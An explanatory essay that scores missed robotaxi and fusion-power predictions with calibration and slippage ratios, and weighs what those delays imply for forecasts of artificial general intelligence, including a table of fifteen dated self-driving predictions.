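# What missed robotaxi and fusion dates can teach forecasters of advanced AI

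## Dated predictions, robotaxis and fusion power

A dated prediction is a claim that a named milestone will arrive by, or not before, a stated time. People have made many such predictions about robotaxis and fusion power. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver or safety monitor on board, now run in several cities, years after the first dates companies gave. People have been forecasting fusion power, electricity from the reaction that heats the sun, since the 1950s, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. People who doubt forecasts of advanced AI often point to both technologies. Many of those AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Some forecasters expect AGI within a few years.

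### Robotaxis and driver assistance

Many cars on sale can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but they are not robotaxis because a person in the driving seat is still responsible. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that provides the usual scale, classifies systems by the roles that designers intended the driver, the system and the rest of the vehicle to play. A car with an assistance system therefore does not become driverless when the driver stops watching the road.

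NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines six levels of driving automation in *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2 the human drives and watches the road, even though a Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time. At Level 3 the system drives but can prompt the human to take over. At Level 4 the system drives without a human driver, but only within limited service areas. At Level 5 it can do so anywhere and in any conditions.

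A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers. Its operator may still employ people elsewhere to help when the car gets stuck, which is called remote assistance. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities where passengers can hail one from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. People cannot buy one in the United States, where, according to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale needs the driver's full attention. The agency avoids the term "self-driving" because people too often misunderstand it.

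### What a fusion power plant has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be very hot and stay dense long enough for some collisions to cause fusion. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from a US think tank, most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than any other fuel. At tens or hundreds of millions of degrees, the electrons come loose from the atoms and the fuel becomes a plasma. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma and melt the wall. Engineers therefore either hold the plasma in a magnetic field or squeeze a tiny pellet of fuel so hard that it fuses before it can fly apart.

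Physicists measure a fusion experiment by its fusion gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put into the fuel. According to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, only one machine has passed Q = 1, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a machine that it hopes will be the second. In December 2022, NIF's fuel released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, about one and a half times the laser energy that hit the target.

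But the whole building drew about 300 megajoules for that shot. In *Fusion Update*, a blog post about a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report, Peter Lobner recommends treating every fusion machine as a black box and comparing the energy that goes in with the energy that comes out. By that measure, NIF returned about 1% of the energy it used, and none of it as electricity.

Some invented but reasonable figures illustrate how far Q = 1 is from a working plant. Suppose the heating equipment turns half of its electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of all the heat back into electricity. Each unit of heating then takes two units of electricity. The plant recovers 0.4 × (Q + 1) units, since the heating energy comes out again along with the fusion energy. At Q = 1, it recovers 0.8 units for every two used. At Q = 4, it recovers all the electricity used for heating,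 but it needs a higher Q to also run the pumps, cool the magnets and produce net electricity, meaning more than the whole plant consumes.

A laser-driven power plant would also have to fire several hundred thousand times as often as NIF. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, published in May 2026, the SLAC physicist Arianna Gleason explains that NIF's lasers fire one to three times a day, while a plant would need about ten shots a second. The plant must also make its own tritium, at rates nobody has demonstrated, and its inner parts must survive years of radiation. The remaining engineering is familiar. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan describes using fusion heat to make steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. Buyers must then be willing to pay the price of the electricity.

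### Thirty years away

The best-known remark about fusion is that it is 30 years away and always will be. Barry Popik, who collects early printings of sayings, cites a 1990 issue of BusinessWeek as the earliest in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*. In that issue, Robert L. Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the remark as something people already said and added that the figure now looked more like 60. In 1991, U.S. News and World Report printed a version without a number, that fusion is the energy source of the future and always will be. Popik traces the form to an older joke about Brazil as the country of the future.

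The idea that fusion power is always decades away is older than the printed versions of the saying. The number of years has varied, though 30 is now the usual one. IFP quotes physicists of the 1970s describing a reactor as "always just 20 years away". Gizmodo's reporter could not find the saying's origin, but did find a recollection from the 1960s that fusion was 50 years away and a 1986 conference panel that put it at 25 to 30.

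Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, proposed a harsher version of the joke in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today (Turchi, 2022). He remembers briefings that put the reactor 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. Under his rule, a programme N years old is always N years from a reactor. When a forecast is on schedule, the remaining wait shrinks by a year every year. In the joke the wait stays the same, and under Turchi's rule it grows by a year every year, so the promised date moves two years later each year.

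Turchi was recalling briefings, not counting forecasts, and individual forecasts can differ widely from his rule. In 1968, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, the physicist David Rose thought that full-scale development could start within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. His total was 25 to 35 years, when the US programme was 17 years old. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) offers a more systematic check. It reviews publications from 1985 to 2022 that made claims about when fusion would arrive. Takeda, who also co-founded a fusion engineering firm, summarises the result as a wait that fell from 28.3 years to 17.8 over about two decades. The wait therefore shrank by roughly half a year per year, whereas the joke implies that it never shrinks and a fixed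 arrival date would shorten it by a full year. According to Popik, a contributor to a British newsgroup about sheds described the same rate in 2006, writing that fusion was 40 years away 30 years ago and was now only 25 years away.

The predicted wait for a technology can stay the same for years without anyone having made a mistake. If success depends on a lucky discovery with the same one-in-30 chance every year, the average wait is 30 years now and will still be 30 years a decade from now if it hasn't happened by then. But fusion researchers mostly forecast from planned sequences of machines, and if the end of a plan gets no closer, something is wrong with the plan. Turchi's explanation is that optimism drives predictions more than facts do until a technology leaves its early exploratory stage. A technology can still arrive after people have told the joke about it. Turchi remembers hearing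 it, with the same 30 years, about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

### Targets, guesses and probabilities

The people who gave the fusion dates above were doing different things, so scoring all the dates the same way would be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

A company's target is a date it works towards and raises money on. Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that other firms promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. A chief executive may set such a date while believing the company has a one-in-five chance of meeting it, because a tight deadline keeps staff and suppliers moving and investors interested. The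 industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026), though the technology is still unproven at commercial scale. A missed target is evidence about the company's planning and candour, but weaker evidence about what its engineers privately expected.

A quoted guess is what an expert tells a reporter or an audience. It may be sincere, but it seldom comes with odds, and publications tend to drop its hedges. Rose's 1968 forecast used "could" and "might" and allowed up to 35 years, but the magazine's headline was "Power within 30 years". Some experts now avoid this problem by declining to give a date. Paz-Soldan talks of a "decadal timescale" and adds that this is no promise of fusion in exactly ten years, which is honest but too vague to score.

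A probabilistic forecast is a statement such as "a 30% chance that a fusion plant sells electricity to a grid by the end of 2035". Only forecasts of this kind can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen, so a single miss is very little evidence of poor calibration.

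A missed date may be only weak evidence of overconfidence if the forecaster gave the milestone a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, and it didn't. You think it equally likely that the forecaster is calibrated or that the things they rate at 30% happen only 10% of the time. The miss had a 70% chance if they are calibrated and a 90% chance if they are overconfident, so your probability of overconfidence should rise from 50% to about 56%. Now suppose the forecaster had said 90%, and you suspected that such events happen only half the time. The miss then had a 10% chance if they are calibrated and a 50% chance if they are overconfident, so your probability of overconfidence should rise from 50% to about 83%.

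A long record can provide stronger evidence. If twenty predictions, each given a 30% chance, all miss, the record favours the suspicion by about 150 to one, provided the predictions are independent. Predictions about one technology usually are not. If a single obstacle delays fusion, every forecast that overlooked it fails, so twenty failures may reflect one shared mistake.

### Measuring lateness

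Most dated predictions about robotaxis and fusion carry no probability, but they can be scored by their slippage ratio, which is the time from the prediction to the event divided by the time predicted. Suppose an engineer announces in January 2010 that a strawberry-picking robot will be on sale by January 2015, and it goes on sale in January 2022. The predicted time was 5 years and the actual time was 12, so the ratio is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact. A ratio below 1 means the event came early, which makes a sceptic's "not before" prediction wrong.

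Suppose instead that by January 2026, sixteen years after the prediction, there is still no robot. The ratio is then at least 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2, and this lower bound rises by 0.2 with every further year. Leaving such cases out would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, since the worst predictions are those whose event still hasn't happened. But a prediction that came due last year has a lower bound barely above 1, whether the event happens next spring or never. The ratio also penalizes lateness more on short forecasts. Being four years late on a one-year forecast scores 5, while being four years late on a 30-year forecast scores 1.13.

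All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what event was predicted. A moving milestone is a target whose definition someone loosens or tightens after the prediction is made. Suppose a firm promises in 2015 that by 2020 it will sell a robot that can clean an ordinary home unsupervised. In 2020 it launches a robot that cleans while a technician watches by video, and says it has kept its promise, which would make the ratio 1. In 2025 it sells one that needs no technician, so the ratio for the original promise is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. A critic then objects that a real cleaning robot would also do the windows, and by that standard the firm is still late. The firm loosened the definition and the critic tightened it, so the same promise has three different scores.

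The remedy is to judge each prediction by its original wording, but that wording is often vague. "Self-driving cars by 2020" might mean a car that anyone can buy or a taxi service in one suburb. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reports that the cars have arrived, but only in some cities. Fusion predictions have the same problem at every stage. According to Lobner's *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported* (2026), Realta Fusion announced on 30 June 2026 that its machine had generated electric power and lit a row of light bulbs. That settles a prediction about the first electricity from a fusion machine, but one about net electricity is still open.

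AGI is a vaguer target than robotaxis or fusion power, and its forecasters also include chief executives with money to raise. But robotaxis and fusion were late for particular reasons, and AI dates deserve the same discount only to the extent that those reasons also apply to AI. If they do apply, and robotaxi and fusion projects typically took twice as long as promised, a five-year AGI forecast would become a ten-year one. A ratio of 4 would make it twenty years.

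## Three views of what the delays imply for AI

People who compare self-driving cars with advanced AI have drawn three conclusions from the missed robotaxi dates. Some think forecasters should heavily discount predicted dates for AI. Some think driving is too unusual a task for its delays to be much evidence about AI. Others think the delays are evidence about how fast people will adopt AI, but not about how fast it will improve. Nearly all of the argument is about driving, and fusion comes up only in passing.

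### Discount AI dates heavily

The case for a heavy discount comes mainly from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the writer Yarrow Bouchard. Put together, their arguments run like this:

1. An AGI could drive a car as well as a person can, so AGI cannot arrive before a car that drives itself wherever a person could.
2. Such a car is still a long way off, decades after the first impressive demonstrations.
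3. Driving should have been one of the easier jobs to automate, because developers had plenty of money and data.
4. Confident, well-informed people gave dates for it anyway, and the dates passed.
5. Therefore AGI is further off than full self-driving, and confident dates for AGI deserve little trust.

In May 2019, Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that the arrival of self-driving cars sets a lower bound on the arrival of AGI. A self-driving car doesn't need human-level intelligence, he wrote, but anything with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive. He took his date for driving from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project. Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence, but by 2019 he expected them to join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years, or by about 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought driving was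 a very low bound, so he expected AGI much later. Eighteen experts whom Martin Ford surveyed for a book had put it at 2099 on average. Brooks, who was one of them, had answered 2200 and later wished he had said 2300.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, explains why driving took so long after it first seemed to work. In an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 that made him think the product was very close. He calls what followed a march of nines. A nine is a digit of reliability, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and a system that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience every nine takes the same amount of work, and Tesla gained two or three during his five years there.

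Suppose a product needs five nines of reliability and each one takes two years. A demonstration that works nine times in ten is ready after two years, and eight years of work remain. Anyone who judges by the demonstration will think the project is almost finished. Karpathy applies this reasoning only to work where failure has severe consequences, but he includes serious software in that, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. In June 2025, he had already warned against treating self-driving as solved, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025).

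Bouchard (2025), in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, uses this history as direct evidence about AGI. Bouchard argues that if more data and training were enough to solve driving, Tesla should have solved it, because it could collect far more driving data than Waymo. But Tesla's progress was slow and incremental. Waymo got further, but it uses detailed maps, limits where its cars go and relies on remote assistance. It had only about 2,000 cars in August 2025, though carmakers had agreed to supply up to 82,000.

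Bouchard blames the robotaxi delays on a general weakness of deep learning, the method behind both driving software and chatbots. It needs huge numbers of examples and copes badly with the long tail, the many situations that are individually rare but together common enough to determine whether a system is safe. Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said in 2021 that handling cases with almost no examples robustly was still an open research problem. Bouchard sees no plausible reason why driving would remain unsolved if AGI were imminent, and doesn't expect AI to replace people in complex office jobs within five to ten years.

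### Must an AGI be able to drive?

Brooks's argument holds if AGI means a system with every human cognitive ability. AGI would then arrive only when AI gained the last of those abilities, so it couldn't arrive before AI could drive as people do.

But AI systems now outdo experts in parts of mathematics, where they have solved problems that had been open for decades, while the systems that drive taxis are still specialised and work only in selected areas. Brooks never claimed that driving would come before mathematics, so this doesn't refute him. It does undercut his use of the bound to argue that AGI is too far off for anyone to say anything sensible about its promise or dangers. An AI that does research and writes software but can't drive could have many of the effects people expect from AGI, and slow progress on driving doesn't limit how soon it could arrive.

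Urmson's figure is also a poor fit for Brooks's argument. Brooks used it to estimate when machines would be able to do something, but the sentence he quoted was about how long driverless cars would take to spread. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo began removing safety drivers from its cars in 2020, well within Urmson's five years.

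Even with a better date for driving, the bound doesn't determine which forecast should change. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 should give full self-driving at least 30% too, since an AGI could drive. If they gave driving only 10%, they could remove the contradiction by lowering the AGI forecast or raising the driving one. Brooks lowers the AGI forecast, because he trusts an engineer with ten years' experience of the problem. Someone with good independent evidence about AI could reasonably raise the driving forecast instead, reasoning that much better AI would help to finish the cars.

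Brooks now separates time scales that his 2019 argument ran together. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) blames bad predictions on people who jump between the time scales of research, hype and adoption. His use of Urmson's figure looks like one of those jumps. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, published in November 2026, he granted that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, were having "tremendous success after success". He warns that these methods may stop producing advances, as steam power did after transforming the world for about 200 years. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show when progress would stop. In the same essay he calls practical fusion more and more likely within ten to twenty years.

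Brooks (2026) has conceded less about cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he argues that Waymo's cars only appear to drive themselves, because three groups of people support them. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. However, he now accepts a service with this kind of support when he scores his own prediction about taxis in 50 cities.

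Karpathy has changed his mind more, at least about software. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese article about his view of AI, traces the change. In October 2025 he thought that really useful agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, might need another ten years of work. That December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026, about five months after giving the ten-year estimate, he had handed most of his coding to agents. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training its models.

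This is one programmer's way of working, and it doesn't show that the later nines of reliability are unnecessary. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone relies on it, while a robotaxi's passenger has no way to check a left turn in advance.

### Driving is a poor guide to AI

That difference is central to the case that Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems safe, made in July 2023. He had just lost a set of even-odds bets that robotaxis would be running in ten US cities by then, and he argued that people were drawing too much from the delay:

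1. Driving depends unusually heavily on never failing in rare, dangerous moments. Most jobs don't.
2. What people find easy is a poor guide to what machines find easy, and driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science, or harder.
3. Most people who knew the field never expected robotaxis so soon, while many of the people building advanced AI do expect it soon.
4. Therefore the lateness of robotaxis is only weak evidence about when AI will do the work of engineers and scientists.

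On reliability, Christiano compares a driver with a software engineer. A driver makes a long run of snap judgments and can't check them, while an engineer writes tests and has time to think. In exceptional moments, the engineer also gains more by seizing opportunities than by avoiding mistakes. A car can't retry a junction, but a system that can check its work and try again can be much more reliable. Suppose an AI system solves a problem on one attempt in four, attempts are independent, and a test always recognises a correct solution. Ten attempts will then produce at least one correct solution about 94% of the time.

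Karpathy's example of leaked personal data is the best reply to this. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so code with a security hole can pass them all. The comparison with driving is therefore weak where an easy check can show whether the work is right, and much stronger where errors stay hidden until they do harm.

Christiano points out that evolution has made people excellent at seeing the world and reacting quickly to it. Driving feels easy because it relies on these old, automatic abilities, while science feels hard because people do it slowly and with effort. This idea, Moravec's paradox, was familiar long before the robotaxi dates began to pass, so it was not invented to excuse the delays. It correctly predicts that AI would do better at mathematics than at everyday physical tasks, and it counts against Bouchard's assumption that driving should have come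 early. Others who share Christiano's view add that a car's software has to run on a computer that fits in the car, so developers can't keep making the software bigger, as AI companies have done with chatbots.

The claim about who made the failed forecasts is less well supported. Christiano attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. Most experts he talked to thought that a 50% chance by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Three people is a small sample, and Urmson, who ran the best-known project, had been hoping for 2020. For AI, Christiano relied on the researchers he most respected, who tended to think his own forecast too cautious. People who expect AGI soon are likely to respect others who do, and are more likely to work on it. But the same selection should have made the car engineers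 optimistic, and by Christiano's account it didn't.

Christiano partly agrees with people who would discount AI dates. He thinks the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger throughout machine learning than benchmark scores suggest, and that he had underestimated it. He also thinks forecasters should put more trust in sceptical priors, the doubts they start with before they look at a technology in detail. He gave his robotaxi milestone a 60% chance in 2016, and in hindsight would have given it 30–40%. He adds that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since whether the cars reached ten cities in seven years or nine depended on many chance events.

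He treats this as a small correction. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. The experience with cars had tempered his forecast, but not enough to push it below 30%. One reason he gives is that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into cars and thousands of hours thinking about AI. The extra hours help only if his basic picture of AI is right, because more study based on a mistaken picture can make a forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate.

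### Expect slow adoption, not slow progress

People can accept that robotaxis were late for reasons that apply to AI and still think that AI itself will improve quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid improvement and a slow transformation of society. They mention self-driving cars only briefly, as an example of public resistance, but their reasoning extends naturally to the delays:

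1. A powerful technology transforms society only as people change their organisations, laws and habits to use it.
2. Those changes happen at the speed of people and institutions, even when the technology improves much faster.
3. Robotaxis show this, since people resist them although they are safer than human drivers.
4. AI will meet similar obstacles in most of the places where it could matter.
5. Therefore dates for AI's effects on society deserve a large discount, and dates for what AI can do deserve a much smaller one.

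Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example of a bottleneck. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how trials could be made faster. This kind of delay is therefore partly a choice, unlike the difficulty of breeding tritium, which regulators can't change. Narayanan and Kapoor had given the background in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue that adoption lags behind invention, partly for safety reasons.

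Karpathy's account of robotaxis fits this view and the case for a heavy discount equally well. He says that Waymo has few cars because they aren't economical yet, and that the company has mostly moved people out of passengers' sight rather than removed the driver. In the same interview, he said he expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries.

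The gap between what AI can do and how people use it is already wide. 凤凰网's article cites a Microsoft report that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and an average of 16.2% in the global South. Karpathy roughly estimates that 20 million people use the most advanced models for complex projects, and that perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. Still, reaching nearly a fifth of working-age people less than four years after ChatGPT's release is quick. Brooks reckons that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though extra copies cost nothing, because businesses don't like to change how they work. The quick uptake of generative AI is compatible with his estimate, because occasional use of a chatbot requires much less change from a business than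 rebuilding its work around one.

AI research is the hardest case for anyone who expects slow adoption to be the main limit on AI. An AI company needs no new law or customers' consent to have its models do research, and it can start using a better model the day it has one. If AI speeds up AI research, the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere will do little to slow AI progress. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that AI is capable enough yet. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Their doubt is about capability rather than adoption, and they base it on tests of AI, not on a comparison with cars.

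### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over facts that people can check, such as whose forecasts failed. Christiano blames headlines, investors and Musk, while Bouchard says that respected people in the industry confidently named years and were badly wrong. If the engineers were as wrong as the headlines, AI researchers' expectation that AGI will come soon is weaker evidence that it will.

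Another question is how much AI work must be as reliable as a robotaxi, and how much of it someone can check and redo like a proof or a program. The speed of experiments matters too. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer whom Bouchard quotes, says that every week or month his company's cars encounter things a driver might experience once in a lifetime. Waymo needed a fleet driving millions of miles to find those cases, and fusion researchers have to build a new machine to reach the next set of conditions. Many AI experiments need only computers, though the largest need a great many.

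The need for permission could slow AI even where the technology works. Regulators, courts and the public can all delay robotaxis, but it is unclear how much of AI's work they could delay in the same way.

The remaining dispute is about AI's own forecasting record, which is more direct evidence than any comparison with another technology. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, a slippage ratio between 1 and 3. These forecasts looked much less far ahead than most AGI forecasts do.

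## How accurate the robotaxi predictions were

Christiano and Bouchard disagree about whose robotaxi forecasts failed. Most of the forecasters made their predictions in public, so readers can check who promised what and how late it was.

### Fifteen dated predictions

The table lists 15 predictions and the occasion on which each was made. A "≥" marks a lower bound, calculated to 5 December 2026, for an event that has not happened yet. Brooks's two entries are "not before" predictions, so a ratio above 1 means he was right.

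| Who and where | Milestone and date | What happened | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, at the signing of California's self-driving law, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, TED talk, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Young people still need one | ≥2.6 |
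| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, Frankfurt motor show, September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | In use in parts of a few countries | ≥1.1 |
| Paul Christiano, bets with acquaintances, April 2016 | 60% chance of driverless ride-hailing in ten US cities by July 2023 | Waymo reached ten metro areas in February 2026 | 1.36 |
| BMW, announcement with Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | Fully automated cars in series production by 2021 | BMW sells none | ≥1.9 |
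| Ford, company announcement, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | ≥1.9 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder, online essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drive nearly all of them | ≥2.0 |
| Elon Musk, call with reporters, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch by the end of 2017 | Tesla has not done it | ≥8.4 |
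| Rodney Brooks, blog, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, not before 2025 | Waymo, February 2026 | 1.2 |
| Rodney Brooks, same list | A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city, not before 2032 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2022 | about 0.3 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla investor event, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 2,000 on the Texas register in December 2026 | ≥4.5 |
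| Paul Christiano, online comment, July 2023 | Even chance of driverless ride-hailing in ten of the 50 largest US cities within 2.5 years | Waymo, February 2026, on a generous count | about 1.0 |
| Elon Musk, earnings call, January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody supervising, in June 2025 | Began in June with a monitor in the car; a few cars went without from January 2026 | 2.4 |
| Elon Musk, earnings call, July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Eight metro areas by November 2026 | ≥3.1 |
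| Elon Musk, shareholders' meeting, December 2026 | 99% confident that unsupervised Teslas will work everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due | – |

People remember bold predictions that failed, so a list like this probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. In nine of the entries, someone at a company gave a date that has now passed. The median ratio for these nine is at least 2.4, and it is still at least 1.9 without Musk's four, so the misses are not all his.

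Some scores depend on how one reads the prediction. Brin said that "ordinary people" would "experience" the cars, and in April 2017 Waymo began inviting Phoenix residents to ride with a safety driver at the wheel. If that counts, his prediction came true slightly before his deadline, with a ratio of 0.9. BMW promised "highly and fully automated" driving, and in 2024 it began selling a Level 3 system in Germany, which drives by itself in some motorway traffic. That would give BMW a ratio of about 1.4 for highly automated driving, the easier half of its promise.

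Ford's ratio rises by almost 0.2 a year, as if the car were merely late, though Ford has abandoned the project. Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. That prediction scores only 1.1 so far because its deadline was so recent, but it is nowhere near coming true. Waymo provides rides at a rate of about 26 million a year across all its cities, roughly 3% of the 828 million that Lyft alone provided in 2024.

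### Musk's dates

Musk has given far more dates than anyone else in the table. Since 2013 he has missed more than two dozen dates for some form of driverless Tesla. From 2016 to 2023 he gave at least one new date every year, and it was never more than about two years away, compared with the constant 30 years in the joke about fusion. Short waits inflate the slippage ratio, which partly explains his ratio of at least 8.4 for the drive across the country.

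Musk kept a few promises, mostly about things Tesla could arrange by itself. In June 2025 a Model Y drove itself from the factory to a customer's home, as he had said it would. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began in April 2026 as planned, though slowly. The predictions he missed were mostly about how well the software would drive and where it would be able to drive.

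Musk predicted about five months ahead that Tesla would launch an unsupervised paid service in Austin in June 2025. Tesla began charging invited passengers for rides there on 22 June, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. Musk was on time if that launch counts, but about seven months late if a robotaxi must have no safety monitor on board.

A month after Tesla launched its robotaxi service, Musk predicted that it would reach half the US population by the end of the year. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) compares that forecast with Tesla's earnings call a year later, when analysts asked about the slow rollout. Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city method, but on the call Tesla's executives explained the details of individual cities,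 each with its own rules. In January 2026, Musk forecast driverless Teslas in dozens of major cities by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, Tesla has them in eight metro areas.

In his latest forecast, on 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders near Austin that he was "99% confident" Tesla's unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere (Ehsan, 2026). Minutes later he was much more cautious about selling Cybercabs to individuals, which Tesla had said in November it would do by the end of 2026. A Cybercab runs only inside a mapped zone, and its owner could not drive it anywhere else. Tesla's driver-assistance software is now approved in nine EU countries, but only with a person supervising it.

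According to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), an Austrian news report, Musk also said that availability would depend on regulators. This makes the prediction hard to score, because nobody can watch a car drive unsupervised in a country that forbids it. At the end of 2027, Musk could say that the software works everywhere and that only the permits are missing.

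Musk was just as sure in 2019. In February he said he was certain that Teslas would be able to complete whole journeys without intervention that year, and in April he said that the million robotaxis would come "next year for sure". A rough way to estimate a probability from a track record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With 25 misses and no successes, that gives 1 in 27, or about 4%, which is far below 99%. This estimate is probably too low, because the software has improved a great deal and the 25 misses were not independent tests.

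### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano (2023) bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen more bets like it. He wanted to test the general principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from the limits of current technology.

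He was not trying to make money. At the 60% probability he gave, an even $100 bet has an expected profit of only $20. At the 30–40% he later thought he should have given, it has an expected loss of $20 to $40. His probability fell to 50–60% by the middle of 2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bets, but all dozen were on the same event, so they count as one missed forecast.

When Christiano conceded in July 2023, he thought that only Phoenix, in 2022, might have met his terms, and that ten cities were at least a couple of years away. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, the company reached ten metro areas on 24 February 2026, when it opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to their first public riders. Christiano had allowed 87 months from April 2016, and it took 118, or 1.36 times as long.

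A simple model supports Christiano's view that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%. Suppose that the chance of reaching ten cities in any given month started at zero in April 2016 and rose steadily. Someone who gave 60% by July 2023 should then have given about 81% by February 2026, when it happened, and someone who gave 10% should have given about 18%. A forecaster's median date is when their probability reaches 50%, so the 60% forecast was about 31 points too high and the 10% forecast about 32 points too low. A forecast of 35% would have reached 55%, which is very close to 50%. The model is invented, and other assumptions would change the numbers, but the people who bet against Christiano were not necessarily better forecasters just because they won.

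How close Christiano was to winning the bet depends on which cities count. In 2023, a commenter listed seven cities where Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was operating or planned to, and added Atlanta as a probable eighth based on the company's job ads. Someone else asked whether all eight counted, which would have left Christiano two cities short of winning. One reply was that a service with an exclusive waiting list is not open to the public. Many of Cruise's users in San Francisco could get a car only between 10pm and 5am, and in only half the city.

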